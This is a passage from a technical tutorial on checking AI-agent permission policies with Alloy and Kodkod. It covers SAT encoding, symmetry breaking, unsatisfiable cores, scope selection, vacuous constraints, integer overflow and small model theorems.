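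### Clauses, solving and decoding

Most SAT solvers read a list of clauses. A clause is a set of variables, some of them negated, joined with "or", and the solver must make every clause true. To convert a nested formula without blowing it up, Kodkod gives names to its parts. If `x` stands for "h0 and g0", three clauses fix its meaning:

```
(not x or h0)    (not x or g0)    (x or not h0 or not g0)
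```

These extra names can far outnumber the original variables. In one of Torlak's benchmarks, a check on the transfer protocol of the Mondex smart card, the tables have 2,512 undecided rows, about as many as the bundle policy has at a scope of twenty. The solver received 38,459 variables and 91,389 clauses.

The solver works by choosing a value for a variable and following the consequences. In the bundle policy it might go like this:

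1. It chooses to make Resource0 confidential, and to let Agent0 read it through Bundle0.
2. No resource can have both labels, so Resource0 is not external. The violation needs an external resource, which must be Resource1.
3. The fact `EachBundleSafe` now prevents Bundle0 from granting Send on Resource1.
4. The agent must be able to send there anyway, so Bundle1 has to grant it, and Agent0 has to hold Bundle1.

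All the clauses are now true, provided the solver leaves the denials false. If it had reached a contradiction, it would have identified the choices that caused it, added a clause ruling out that combination, and gone back to an earlier choice. Because of these learned clauses, the solver doesn't have to try all 10<sup>52</sup> assignments.

Kodkod decodes the solution by writing a row for each true variable. In this counterexample, 11 of the 24 variables are true: five for the atoms that exist, two for the bundles that Agent0 holds, two for the grants and two for the labels. The solver does not minimize its solutions, so the displayed instance may contain irrelevant rows, such as one in which an agent delegates to itself. An administrator who wants the simplest counterexample can lower the scope until the check passes and then raise it by one.

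### Symmetry breaking

Agent3 and Agent4 differ only in name. If the solver has shown that no violation occurs when Agent3 holds two particular bundles, repeating the search with Agent4 in its place is redundant. There are 5! = 120 ways to assign names to five agents, and as many each for five bundles and five resources, so one case can appear in up to 120³ = 1,728,000 versions.

Read and Send are not interchangeable, because different rules apply to them and each has a fixed atom. Torlak and Jackson illustrate this with a traffic light whose rules refer to green by name, so only yellow and red are interchangeable. Entering real data removes symmetries for the same reason. Once an administrator has named five bundles and five resources, only the agents can still be permuted, in 120 ways.

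Kodkod looks for groups of interchangeable atoms by examining the bounds. It starts with all atoms in one group and splits a group whenever a bound distinguishes between its members. For the bundle policy, the final groups are the agents, the bundles, the resources, Read alone and Send alone. This quick method can miss symmetries when the bounds contain a lot of specific data. Torlak also tried an exact method, but it timed out on 35% of her 40 benchmarks. The quick method never took more than a tenth of a second.

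Kodkod then adds constraints that remove duplicates. It writes the variables in a fixed order as a string of zeros and ones, and requires that swapping two interchangeable atoms does not produce a smaller string. Suppose the string begins with `h0` and `h1`, which record whether Agent0 holds Bundle0 and Bundle1. If Agent0 holds only Bundle0, the string begins with "10". Swapping the bundles gives "01", which is smaller, so the constraint keeps only the second version. At least one version of every case survives, so this cannot hide a violation. Some duplicates also survive, because Kodkod adds constraints for only some of the 1.7 million relabelings.

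The solver finished all 40 of Torlak's benchmarks with these constraints, but failed to finish 22 of them within five minutes without them. The constraints helped mainly on problems without a solution, where the solver has to rule out every possibility. On the two Alloy benchmarks that had a solution, symmetry breaking made the search 25 to 29 times slower, although it still took only about two seconds at most. This is probably because the constraints remove most copies of each solution, leaving fewer for the solver to find. Symmetry breaking therefore helps most when a policy check is going to pass, since there is no counterexample to find.

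### What an unsatisfiable core reveals

When a check passes, the basic output is only that the solver found no counterexample. An unsatisfiable core partly explains why. It is a subset of the constraints that contradict one another even without the rest.

Kodkod extracts the core from the solver's proof that no solution exists. The solver builds this proof by combining clauses until it reaches a contradiction. For example, it infers "not *b*" from "not *b* or *c*" and "not *c*". Kodkod traces the contradiction back to the clauses that led to it, and then to the rules that produced those clauses. These usually include some unnecessary rules. Kodkod can then remove one rule at a time and solve again, keeping the learned clauses that remain valid, until every remaining rule is needed for the contradiction.

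Reducing the initial core to a minimal one is worth the time. On 25 benchmarks, Torlak found that the initial cores were on average 2.6 times as large as the minimal ones. In a model of a hotel's electronic locks with 59 constraints, the initial core contained 53, too many to explain much. The minimal core contained 31 and took 14 seconds to find.

For the repaired bundle policy, the minimal core contains only the repair and the negated assertion. Because `EachBundleSafe` is not in the core, the administrator can tell that the repair works without that rule and doesn't have to delete it and check again.

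Cores can also expose a check that passes for the wrong reason. Suppose an administrator adds folders to the unrepaired policy and writes a rule that every resource lies inside some folder. Folders are resources too, and another rule forbids cycles. In a finite instance no resource can satisfy both rules, because the chain of folders above it must either end or return to an earlier folder. So there are no resources, no agent can leak one, and the check passes. The mistake is visible in the core, which contains the two folder rules, the negated assertion and perhaps some declarations, but no rule about bundles or denials.

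Torlak demonstrates the same kind of error with a model of lists, where a rule accidentally excluded every list. After correcting it, she checked a property meant to test three rules defining when one list is a prefix of another. The check passed, but the core contained only one of the three rules, so the property would have held even if the other two had been wrong. Similarly, if a policy author's check should depend on five rules that protect customer data and the core contains only one of them, the check is no evidence that the other four are correct.

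A third use is to detect a scope that is too small. Torlak checked a property of prefixes with a scope of three, and one of the three rules was missing from the core. The rule appeared at a scope of four, and the core stayed the same up to a scope of eight. She took this as a sign that four was the smallest useful scope.

That sign is not reliable for policies. The original bundle policy passes its check at a scope of one bundle because a violation requires two. Apart from declarations, the core contains only `EachBundleSafe` and the negated assertion. It looks like a sensible argument that each agent is safe because each bundle is safe, and nothing in it indicates that the argument works only for agents with a single bundle. Raising the scope to two produces the counterexample, so an author should compare cores across several scopes.

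### How solving time grows with the scope

Torlak and Jackson timed two designs at two sizes each. One is Dijkstra's method for keeping programs from using a resource at the same time, and the other is a method for computers in a ring to elect a leader. The times below are in whole seconds, for Kodkod with the solver MiniSat. Each size is the total number of atoms, not the scope per signature, so the bundle policy at a scope of five has size 17.

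| Design | Atoms | SAT variables | Clauses | Translation | Solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | 30 | 20,080 | 120,097 | 3 s | 0 s |
| Mutual exclusion | 45 | 67,695 | 543,597 | 19 s | 5 s |
| Leader election | 15 | 8,665 | 29,590 | 1 s | 0 s |
| Leader election | 24 | 45,136 | 183,484 | 3 s | 76 s |

For leader election, 60% more atoms produced about six times as many clauses, and the solving time rose from less than a second to over a minute. Another solver, zChaff, also finished the smaller version in less than a second but timed out on the larger one. The absolute times are long out of date because the computer was a Pentium 4, but a check can still run instantly at one scope and become impractical with a few more atoms.

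The number of variables is a poor guide to solving time, which depends more on the structure of the rules. In Torlak's later measurements, a model of trees with only 56 undecided rows took 56 seconds to solve, while a file system with 3,810 took about two seconds. Only the file system had an instance to find, but times also varied among checks without one. A check with 288 undecided rows took 23 seconds, and another with 14,640 took 14 seconds.

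The workable scope varies just as much. Torlak raised the scope of each benchmark until an instance turned up or the search for a minimal core took more than five minutes. The last scope before either happened was 7 for the trees and 60 for one property of lists. Solving time can also depend on the order in which Kodkod translates the constraints; MiniSat took from one and a half to five minutes on the same Mondex check.

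A policy author therefore has to find the practical limit by trial and error. It makes sense to start at a scope of two or three, where most mistakes in the model will show up, and raise it until the check takes longer than the author is willing to wait. If the limit is too low, merging tools that the rules treat alike or fixing the contents of tables that are already known will often help more than a faster computer. The author can also raise the scope for each signature separately. For example, a policy with complicated rules about bundles but simple ones about agents might use `for 8 but 2 Agent`.

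### Portus, an alternative engine

A SAT solver receives only separate true-or-false variables, so it loses some of the structure of the original tables. For example, if every resource had exactly one owner, ownership would be a function from resources to agents. With 20 resources and 20 agents, Kodkod would need 400 variables for the possible pairs, plus clauses requiring each resource to have exactly one owner.

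*PORTUS* (Dancy, Day and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative engine that can keep such functions. Portus translates an Alloy model into first-order logic with several kinds of object. The Fortress library then adds the size limits and passes the problem to an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving with theories and can handle functions and equality directly. For instance, if two names refer to the same resource, the solver can immediately infer that they have the same owner.

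The search remains finite because Fortress creates a fixed set of objects for each kind, expands statements about "every" object over that set, and requires every function's values to come from it. Fortress also breaks symmetries and computes transitive closure by repeated squaring, as Kodkod does. Portus uses an SMT solver to search within the scope, whereas other researchers have connected Alloy to SMT solvers to remove the scope altogether.

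Dancy and colleagues compared Portus with Kodkod on 63 expert-written Alloy models and found it competitive overall, and better at scaling for the hard signatures of some models. They present Portus as an additional solver, not a replacement, because they believe no solver is best for every problem. They built it into the Alloy Analyzer 6, so a policy author can try it on an existing policy without rewriting the rules, although it does not yet support every feature of the language.

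The bundle policy may not gain much from switching to Portus. Its main fields, `holds`, `grants` and `denied`, can each link an atom to any number of others, so none of them is a function. Portus would represent them as true-or-false conditions on pairs and triples, which is close to what Kodkod already does. A policy in which every file has one owner, every agent one supervisor and every task one budget would be a better candidate.

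## What a counterexample proves and what its absence proves

Whichever engine runs the search, a counterexample at any scope refutes the property, while finding none rules out violations only within that scope. Milicevic and Jackson's *Preventing Arithmetic Overflows in Alloy* explains why a counterexample is valid beyond the scope searched. Relational operators such as join and union only combine atoms that the instance already contains, so Alloy's formulas don't need a special meaning for small instances. The counterexample with one agent, two bundles and two resources can therefore occur under the administrator's rules, and a company with 5,000 agents could reproduce it with one of them.

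The same asymmetry applies when the administrator looks for an example instead of a violation:

| Command | The Analyzer finds an instance | The Analyzer finds none |
|---|---|---|
| `check` | The rules allow a violation | No violation exists up to the scope, but a larger one may |
| `run` | The rules allow the task | No example exists up to the scope, but a larger one may |

Suppose a payment needs one agent to request it and a different agent to approve it. With a scope of one agent, `run` finds no example, and an administrator might conclude that the policy blocks all payments. With a scope of two, `run` finds an example. Clifton, in *Alloy Scope Selection, Examples*, warns students about a similar command that requires two different nodes. If the scope is too small for both, the Analyzer reports that it found no instance but gives no error.

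A counterexample refutes the property for the model as written, which may differ from the policy the administrator had in mind. She may object that nobody at her company would give one agent both bundles. If a program enforces that custom, the model is missing a rule and she should add it. Otherwise the custom is only a habit, and the counterexample shows a real gap in the policy.

Raising the scope normally keeps every counterexample, because a scope is a maximum and the larger search includes the smaller instances. The exception is a signature with an exact size, such as the rules in a first-match list, because the ordering module fixes their number. If the model also requires every rule to cover something, a check could fail with three rules and pass with four, so the author should run it at each size. A search that runs out of time does not show whether a counterexample exists.

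### The small scope hypothesis

The usual reason for trusting a clean check is the small scope hypothesis, that most design errors have a small counterexample. Daniel Jackson defends it by comparing the search with testing. Kuncak and Jackson write in *On Relational Analysis of Algebraic Datatypes* (2005) that exhausting a huge space of small cases works better than trying far fewer cases, even if some of those are larger. For example, a tester could write a thousand configurations for the bundle policy, including one with 50 agents, and never combine the two bundles that violate it, while a search with a scope of two bundles is certain to cover that pair.

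Some of the evidence is retrospective. Alloy users have rerun finished analyses at various scopes and found that a small scope would have revealed every bug they knew of. In a study of five web security mechanisms, for example, every known bug appeared within a scope of 8. The weakness of these studies is that the original analysis would probably also have missed a bug that needs 30 objects, so nobody would have counted it.

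Planting the bugs avoids most of this problem, because the experimenter knows how many there are. Marinov, Andoni and colleagues did this in *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures* (2003) with ten Java data structures, such as search trees and heaps. A program made between 205 and 297 faulty copies of each, usually by changing one operator, variable or method call. Another program generated every valid input up to a given size, and the researchers counted the faulty copies that behaved differently from the original on at least one input. The table gives the percentage caught for five of the structures.

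| Data structure | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Scope 5 | Scope 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search tree | 26.1 | 69.9 | 79.8 | 98.5 | 99.3 |
| Heap in an array | 39.1 | 43.8 | 69.7 | 89.8 | 96.7 |
| Binomial heap | 31.2 | 62.7 | 89.7 | 94.9 | 96.9 |
| Linked list | 58.2 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Sorted list | 33.3 | 52.8 | 90.0 | 96.5 | 97.4 |

At the largest scopes tested, five or seven, the inputs detected more than 90% of the faulty copies for eight of the ten structures, and about 89% and 90% for the other two. These figures understate the result because some changes don't affect what a program does, so no test could detect them. Marinov and colleagues inspected a selection of the undetected copies for one of the two structures with lower rates, and all of them had changes of this kind.

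They also tested Jackson's comparison directly. For each structure, they compared the complete set of inputs at the second-largest scope with a random sample of the same size from the largest scope. The complete set caught more faults for five structures, the same number for three, and fewer for two.

At a scope of three, Alloy's default, three in ten faults in the array heap and one in five in the search tree were still undetected. One fault in the search tree is in a loop that removes an element. With up to four nodes, the loop never runs more than once and the faulty version works correctly, but with five nodes the loop never stops. Trees with four nodes had already exercised every line of the removal code, so the usual measure of test coverage did not reveal the fault.

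### Evidence from logic programs

Permission rules are more like logic programs than like Java loops. In *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment on 20 benchmark answer-set programs. In answer-set programming, a programmer writes rules and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. They planted up to 300 faults in each program and measured scope as the number of different constants in the input, such as the nodes of a graph.

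For a program that decides which nodes of a graph can reach one another, inputs with one constant caught 25% of the faulty versions, those with two caught 96%, and those with three caught all of them. For other programs, the detection rate jumped suddenly. In a labyrinth puzzle, the inputs caught 7% of the faulty versions at a scope of seven and 94% at eight. Someone who raised the scope from six to seven would have seen almost no change and might have stopped.

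As a rule of thumb, Oetsch and colleagues set the starting scope to the number of constants the program mentions plus the largest number of different variables in any one rule. None of their programs needed more than a few constants beyond that. The rule also gives a sensible scope for the bundle policy if it is applied to each signature separately. Written out without joins, a violation involves one agent, two bundles (one that lets it read and one that lets it send) and two resources (one confidential and one external), which is the smallest scope at which the policy fails.

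Oetsch and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether passing every test up to a given scope implies that a program is correct, even for a simple class of logic programs without negation. For some narrower classes of formula, it is possible to compute a scope large enough to make the check conclusive, and Momtahan sketches how to do this for certain Alloy formulas in *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy*.

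Researchers still don't fully understand why small cases reveal so much. *Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) gives a partial explanation for programs that do essentially the same thing on a smaller version of their input. For some of these programs, it is possible to prove that if any input causes a failure, a small one does. Many permission rules are similar. If an agent can leak a file, it can usually still leak it after the 40 other agents are removed from the instance.

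The small scope hypothesis is a claim about errors in general, so passing a check only raises the odds that a particular policy is correct. Suppose half of all first drafts contain an error, and a scope of three reveals 90% of those errors. Out of 100 drafts, 45 fail the check and 55 pass, but one in 11 of those that pass is still wrong. If a larger scope reveals 98% of the errors, one in 51 passing drafts is wrong. These inputs are invented, since nobody seems to have planted faults in a large set of agent policies and measured how many each scope catches.

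### A policy that fails only with seven bundles

The bundle policy supports the hypothesis, since its check already fails at a scope of two bundles. But it is easy to write a policy for which the default scope is useless. Suppose the program that adds the repair's denials skips agents with seven or more bundles, perhaps because a developer wanted to save time on the largest accounts. The rule becomes:

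```alloy
pred PartialRepair {
  all a: Agent |
    (#a.holds < 7 and
     some a.holds.grants[Read] & Confidential)
      implies Send -> External in a.denied
}

check {
  PartialRepair implies no a: Agent | bothPowers[a]
} for 3 but 7 Bundle
```

The symbol `#` gives the number of rows in a table, here the number of bundles the agent holds. With seven bundles, the Analyzer finds an agent that can read a confidential file and send it out. The check passes with six or fewer, and the result looks the same as it does for the correct repair.

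The number appears in the rule here, so an author can find it by reading. The scope for bundles should be large enough to allow counts on both sides of any number that the rules compare the bundle count with. If the seven is only a cutoff, the author can instead replace it with a two in the model, which produces the same kind of mistake at a scope of two bundles. This doesn't work if other rules depend on the exact value.

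In practice people keep scopes low. In *Larger scope to make sure?*, a discussion on the Alloy forum, a newcomer is surprised that the commonly quoted range is only three to five, and the reply confirms that scopes are usually low because the number of combinations explodes. *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026) measured how checking time grows with scope for software designs written by a language model. Each increase of one in the scope multiplied the time by a large factor, at least ten for some designs, and the experiments used a scope of three because every check then took less than a minute. At a factor of ten, going from three to seven would turn a ten-second check into one that takes more than a day, which is a good reason to raise the limit only for the signature that the number concerns, as the command above does for bundles.

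### Contradictory constraints

A large enough scope is no help if the model itself is wrong. Suppose the administrator wants every agent to have another agent as its supervisor, and nobody to supervise themselves through a chain of others. She adds a field and a fact to the original, unrepaired policy:

```alloy
sig Agent {
  holds: set Bundle,
  denied: Tool -> Resource,
  supervisor: one Agent
}

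fact NoCircularSupervision {
  no a: Agent | a in a.^supervisor
}
```

If every agent must have a supervisor and supervision can't form a cycle, the only instances Alloy can find have no agents. Alloy's instances are finite, and a finite chain of supervisors must either end, which breaks the first rule, or return to an earlier agent, which breaks the second. An infinite set of agents could satisfy both rules, with each agent reporting to the next forever. The same conflict arises between the rule that every resource lies inside some folder and the rule against cycles of folders.

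`NoAgentHasBoth` now passes at every scope, although the policy still has the same flaw. Any other assertion that no agent does something, or that all agents do, also passes. These results are vacuous, meaning that they are true only because there are no agents for them to apply to. Raising the scope from three to ten makes them look more reliable without testing anything.

The empty command `run {}` still finds an instance, one without agents, so a better test is to ask for an agent:

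```alloy
run { some Agent } for 5
```

This finds nothing. That could also mean the scope is too small, but five agents should be enough for a policy that is supposed to work with one. Changing `one Agent` to `lone Agent` in the supervisor field fixes the problem by letting an agent at the top answer to a person. The Analyzer then finds an agent, and the original check fails again, as it should.

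A similar test is useful when a language model writes the rules. *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Writing Alloy Formulas* (2025) notes that a formula with no instances is most likely wrong, and the Analyzer can detect this immediately.

Rules can also be too strict without excluding every agent. With the word `set` missing from the `holds` field, for example, `run { some Agent }` succeeds, but `NoAgentHasBoth` still can't fail. The author therefore has to ask for the situation in which the danger could arise:

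```alloy
run {
  some a: Agent | some disj b, c: Bundle | b + c in a.holds
}
```

The word `disj` requires `b` and `c` to be different bundles. If no agent can hold two bundles, a check on combinations of bundles is pointless.

A more thorough approach is to list several situations that the policy should allow and several that it should exclude before writing the rules. Cunha and Macedo (2025) note that writing such scenarios by hand is tedious and error-prone, so people may skip it. They tested whether language models, mainly GPT-5, could generate them for Alloy from requirements in plain English. Mistakes in the properties being checked also occur outside Alloy. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) found such mistakes in open-source projects that use two bounded checkers for C and Rust code.

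For the supervision rules, `run { some Agent }` exposes the problem. For any other assertion, the corresponding test is a `run` command that requires the objects and links a violation would need, without requiring the violation itself.

### Objects that the instance leaves out

A counterexample can also be misleading when the property requires an object to exist and the Analyzer has left it out. Kuncak and Jackson illustrate this with lists. A list is either empty or consists of a first element and the rest, which is another list. In a programming language, one can always make a new list by putting an element in front of an existing list. The corresponding assertion is that for every element and every list, there is a list with that element first and that list as the rest.

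The Analyzer refutes the assertion with an instance that contains only an element and the empty list. The one-element list doesn't exist in that instance because nothing in the model requires it to. The assertion is true of lists in a program, so the counterexample is a false alarm.

Adding the statement as a fact, which Kuncak and Jackson call a generator axiom, removes the false alarm. Together with a rule against circular lists, however, it also removes every other counterexample that contains an element, even a counterexample to the claim that 0 equals 1. If there is one element, there must be a list of length one, then a list of length two, and so on without end. No finite instance can contain them all, so only instances without elements remain. The administrator's supervision rules failed for the same reason, since they too require an endless chain.

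Kuncak and Jackson solve this by leaving out the generator axiom and restricting the assertions instead. An inner "there is" must range over a set that the outer variables determine, such as the parts of a list already named, rather than over all lists. For example, the assertion that every nonempty list is an element followed by one of its own parts meets this condition and causes no false alarm.

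The Analyzer searches for a counterexample by negating the assertion, which turns "there is a list" into "every list fails". Whether every list fails can depend on which lists the instance contains. The condition works because "every part of list *c* fails" doesn't depend on that, provided that the instance contains all the parts of each list in it. If such a failure occurs in a small instance, it also occurs among all the infinitely many lists.

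Kuncak and Jackson prove that if the negated assertion has the required form, it holds in the infinite world exactly when it holds in some finite piece that includes the parts of every object in it. Every counterexample to such an assertion is therefore real, and every real violation appears at some finite scope. The theorem gives no limit for that scope, so a check that finds no counterexample still covers only the sizes searched. The result applies to lists and to other structures in which each object has only finitely many objects below it, even if objects share parts or the structure contains cycles.

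Permission policies have their own version of this trap. Suppose the company's software can merge any two bundles into a new one, and the administrator writes that as an assertion:

```alloy
assert Mergeable {
  all b, c: Bundle | some d: Bundle |
    d.grants = b.grants + c.grants
}
```

The Analyzer returns an instance with two bundles, each letting an agent read a different calendar, and no third bundle that covers both. Whether this is a false alarm depends on what `Bundle` stands for. If it means the bundles the company has already created, a bundle covering both really is missing. If it means any bundle the software could create, the instance is merely incomplete.

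Now suppose she gets rid of the counterexample by turning `Mergeable` into a fact. This fact does have finite instances containing agents and bundles, so `run { some Agent }` succeeds. But the original check, `NoAgentHasBoth`, now passes even though she has repaired nothing. The facts now require that every merged bundle exists and that every bundle is safe. Merging a bundle that reads confidential files with one that sends externally would produce an unsafe bundle, so the two can't both exist, and the new fact rules out the combination that the check was meant to find.

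The fact also uses up the scope. If three bundles each hold one different grant, their mergers require four more bundles, for seven in all. At the default scope of three, the Analyzer can't examine even this simple case.

She can avoid the problem by not requiring a merged bundle at all. The expression `b.grants + c.grants` already describes what it would contain, so she can check that directly:

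```alloy
check {
  all b, c: Bundle |
    no (b.grants + c.grants)[Read] & Confidential or
    no (b.grants + c.grants)[Send] & External
} for 3
```

With `Mergeable` removed from the facts, this fails and returns the reading bundle and the sending bundle.

A `some` inside an `all` that ranges over a whole signature is a warning sign in an assertion. The best test of a fact added to stop a false alarm is to rerun an older check that should fail, such as `NoAgentHasBoth` on the unrepaired policy. If the check now passes, the fact also rules out real violations.

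### Numbers that wrap around

Alloy's counterexamples are always real, except that arithmetic can produce false ones. A join of two tables never needs a new atom, but the sum of two numbers may be larger than any number in the instance. Alloy represents each integer with a fixed number of bits, four by default, which gives a range from −8 to 7. In the older treatment of overflow, a result that is too large wraps around to the negative end, so 7 + 1 is −8.

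Milicevic and Jackson give examples with three-bit integers, which range from −4 to 3. The sum of 3 and 1 is −4, so the Analyzer finds a counterexample to the claim that two positive numbers have a positive sum. A set with four members has a size of −4. Few people would check such claims directly, but many models depend on them implicitly.

Their larger example is Prim's algorithm, a standard method for connecting all the points of a network at the lowest total cost. The method is correct, but the Analyzer reported supposedly cheaper networks whose total costs had wrapped around to lower numbers. Requiring the total to be positive wouldn't have helped, since a large enough sum wraps around to positive numbers again. Checking an agent policy that adds up costs against a spending limit could produce the same false alarms.

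Milicevic and Jackson fixed this in Alloy 4.2 by adding an option called "Forbid Overflows", which excludes cases in which the arithmetic overflows. It treats the result of an overflow as undefined rather than as a wrong number, and limits "for every" and "there is" to values for which the rest of the formula is defined. With the option on, the check of Prim's algorithm found no counterexample for up to five points, ten connections and numbers from −16 to 15.

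The option removes false alarms but can't find violations that need larger numbers. Suppose company policy says that no agent may hold more than seven bundles, and no rule in the model enforces this:

```alloy
assert AtMostSeven { all a: Agent | #a.holds <= 7 }

check AtMostSeven for 3 but 8 Bundle
check AtMostSeven for 3 but 8 Bundle, 5 Int
```

The assertion is false, and a scope of eight bundles is large enough for a violation, but the first command still passes. If integers wrap around, an agent that holds eight bundles appears to hold −8, which is less than seven. If overflows are forbidden, the Analyzer excludes that agent from the search. The second command uses five bits, which extends the range to 15, so the Analyzer finds the agent with eight bundles.

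Authors can often avoid the issue by not counting. For example, they can write `some disj b, c: Bundle | b + c in a.holds` to express that an agent holds at least two bundles. This works at any bit width, while `#a.holds > 1` depends on the range. When a rule needs numbers, the author should make sure the range covers the largest count or sum possible within the scope, then repeat the check with one more bit. If the result changes, the earlier one was caused by the bit width.

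## Properties that a finite scope settles completely

A search that finds no violation within a finite scope proves the property in two cases. The first is that the system has no more objects than the scope allows. The second is that a theorem guarantees that if any violation exists, one exists within the scope.

### Checking a system at its exact size

A company that runs three agents can enter them by name:

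```alloy
abstract sig Agent {
  holds: set Bundle,
  denied: Tool -> Resource
}
one sig MailAgent, CodeAgent, SalesAgent extends Agent {}
```

Together, `abstract` and `one` mean that exactly these three agents exist. If the administrator declares the bundles, tools and resources in the same way, the search covers the company's actual system, and a pass proves the property for that system.

A modeler can leave some tables unspecified, such as `holds`, which records which permission bundles each agent has. With three agents and five bundles, there are 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 ways to fill in `holds`, and one check covers them all. A company can then reassign bundles without rerunning the check, but it needs to rerun it if it adds an agent or changes what a bundle grants.

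*Modal Object Diagrams* (2014) describes an Alloy-based check of software designs. The check gives a complete answer about whether a particular example fits a design, because the number of objects in the example determines the scope. To check whether the design guarantees a general rule, the user has to choose the scope, and the check can miss violations larger than that scope.

If the number of agents matters but their names don't, the keyword `exactly` fixes the number, as in `for 3 but exactly 5 Agent`. Suppose the assertion is that every agent has another agent that could take over its work. With a maximum of five agents, the Analyzer returns a counterexample in which the company has a single agent, which is a false alarm if the company always has five. With exactly five, it finds no violation, but that result no longer applies if the company shuts down all but one.

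An administrator can usually list the agents, bundles, tools and labels. Resources are harder to list, because agents create new files and anyone can register a new email address. The arguments of a tool call, such as a file path or the text of a message, have no fixed number of values, and a session has no fixed number of calls. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, proposes checking rules such as "no external email without approval" on a simplified finite model in which the language model may choose any action. It lists the explosion in the number of states over long tasks as one of the main obstacles.

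The bundle policy avoids two of these problems. It has no steps, because an agent's permissions depend only on the tables, and it reduces every argument to a resource with or without a label. But the number of resources is still unlimited, and so are the numbers of agents and bundles if the administrator wants the result to hold as the company grows.

### The Bernays–Schönfinkel–Ramsey theorem

*CDDiff* (2014), which uses Alloy to compare versions of a software design, leaves as future work the question of when one can prove that a certain scope is "good enough" to replace an unlimited search. Logicians had answered a version of this question by 1930. Paul Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel published a theorem in 1928 about sentences of the following form, and Frank Ramsey extended it two years later to sentences that use equality:

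> there exist *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub> such that for all *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>m</sub>, φ

The formula φ contains no quantifiers or functions, but it may contain constants, which are names for particular objects. If a sentence of this form is true in any structure, it is true in one with at most *n* + *c* objects, where *c* is the number of constants.

A result of this kind is a small model theorem, and this one has a short proof:

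1. Take any structure in which the sentence is true, even an infinite one. Pick objects that can serve as *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub>.
2. Keep those objects and the ones that the constants name, at most *n* + *c* in all. Delete every other object, along with every table row that contains a deleted object.
3. In the original structure, φ was true for every choice of *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>m</sub>, including every choice among the kept objects. For such a choice, the truth of φ depends only on rows made up of kept objects, and the deletion did not change those rows. So φ is still true, and the sentence holds in the small structure.

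(If *n* and *c* are both zero, traditional logic requires keeping one arbitrary object, because it does not allow empty structures. Alloy does.)

The proof also explains the restrictions. Deleting objects can't break a rule about every object, because it leaves fewer cases to satisfy. But it can break a rule that requires another object to exist for each one, because that other object may have been deleted. Functions cause the same problem, because step 2 may have deleted a function's value for a kept object.

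### The scope for the repaired bundle policy

For a `check`, the sentence in question consists of the facts and the negated assertion. Written out without joins, the negated assertion for the bundle policy is that there exist an agent *a*, bundles *b* and *c*, and resources *r* and *s* such that:

- *a* holds *b*, *b* grants Read on *r*, *r* is confidential, and *a* has no denial for Read on *r*.
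- *a* holds *c*, *c* grants Send on *s*, *s* is external, and *a* has no denial for Send on *s*.

The repair is a rule about every agent, bundle and pair of resources. If the agent holds the bundle, the bundle grants Read on the first resource, that resource is confidential and the second is external, then the agent has a denial for Send on the second. `EachBundleSafe` is also a rule about every bundle and pair of resources. The declarations add rules about every resource and every tool: no resource is both confidential and external, and every tool is either Read or Send.

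So the whole sentence has the right form, with five objects after "there exist" and two constants, Read and Send. The theorem gives a limit of seven objects. Its proof gives something more useful, because it identifies which seven to keep: one agent, two bundles, two resources and the two tools. The labels cause no difficulty, since each is just a one-column table and a kept resource keeps its label. This command is therefore enough:

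```alloy
check { Repair implies no a: Agent | bothPowers[a] }
  for 2 but 1 Agent
```

The Analyzer finds no counterexample, which proves that the repair works for any number of agents, bundles and resources. The earlier check at a scope of three was already a proof, because that scope includes this one. The contradiction is also easy to find by hand in such a small case. Since *a* can read the confidential *r* through *b*, and *s* is external, the repair gives *a* a denial for Send on *s*, but the second line of the violation requires that *a* have no such denial.

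The calculation doesn't depend on whether the policy is safe, and it gives the same scope for the original policy, whose violation is exactly this size. An administrator who had calculated the scope beforehand would not have trusted the check that passed with only one bundle.

### Quantifiers that Alloy's notation hides

People rarely write Alloy rules with all the quantifiers in front, so checking whether the theorem applies takes some care. A field's multiplicity often adds quantifiers that aren't written out. For a field declared with `one`, the Analyzer adds a constraint that the field relates every atom of the signature to exactly one atom. Practical Alloy's *Model finding* shows this with a field in its file system. The following table gives the effect of each multiplicity for a new field of Agent that records which people approve the agent's actions.

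| Declaration | Requirement for every agent | "There is" inside "for every"? |
|---|---|---|
| `approver: set Human` | none | no |
| `approver: lone Human` | any two of its approvers are the same person | no |
| `approver: some Human` | there is at least one approver | yes |
| `approver: one Human` | there is an approver, and any two are the same | yes |

The Analyzer negates assertions, so they behave the opposite way to facts. Negating "for every agent there is an approver" gives "there is an agent such that every human fails to be its approver", which has the form the theorem needs. An assertion can therefore use the simple "for every, there is" pattern, which would not have that form in a fact.

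Comparisons of whole tables also contain implicit quantifiers. The assertion `Mergeable` was that for every two bundles *b* and *c* there is a bundle *d* whose grants are the union of theirs. Its negation is that there are two bundles *b* and *c* such that the grants of every bundle *d* differ from their union. Two sets of grants differ when there is a tool and a resource on which they disagree, and these may vary with *d*. The negated assertion therefore has a "there is" inside a "for every", so the 1928 theorem doesn't cover it.

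### "For every, there is" with several signatures

Alloy's signatures let the theorem cover more cases. Suppose every agent must have a human approver, and an assertion about a single agent *a* fails in some huge company. The small version of that company needs only *a* and its approver, because the rule requires nothing of humans.

Now suppose the approver must instead be an agent. The small version has to keep *a*, the approver of *a*, the approver of that approver, and so on. The chain might return to an earlier agent, but other rules can prevent this. For example, the company might require that an approver always outranks the agent it approves, that no agent outranks itself, and that rank is transitive, so if one agent outranks a second and the second outranks a third, the first outranks the third. Only an infinite set of agents, or an empty one, can satisfy all these rules, and the supervision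 rules had the same problem.

The Skolem function for "every agent has a human approver" maps agents to humans, so it cannot be applied to its own result. If the property is "every agent has an agent approver", the function maps agents to agents and can be applied repeatedly.

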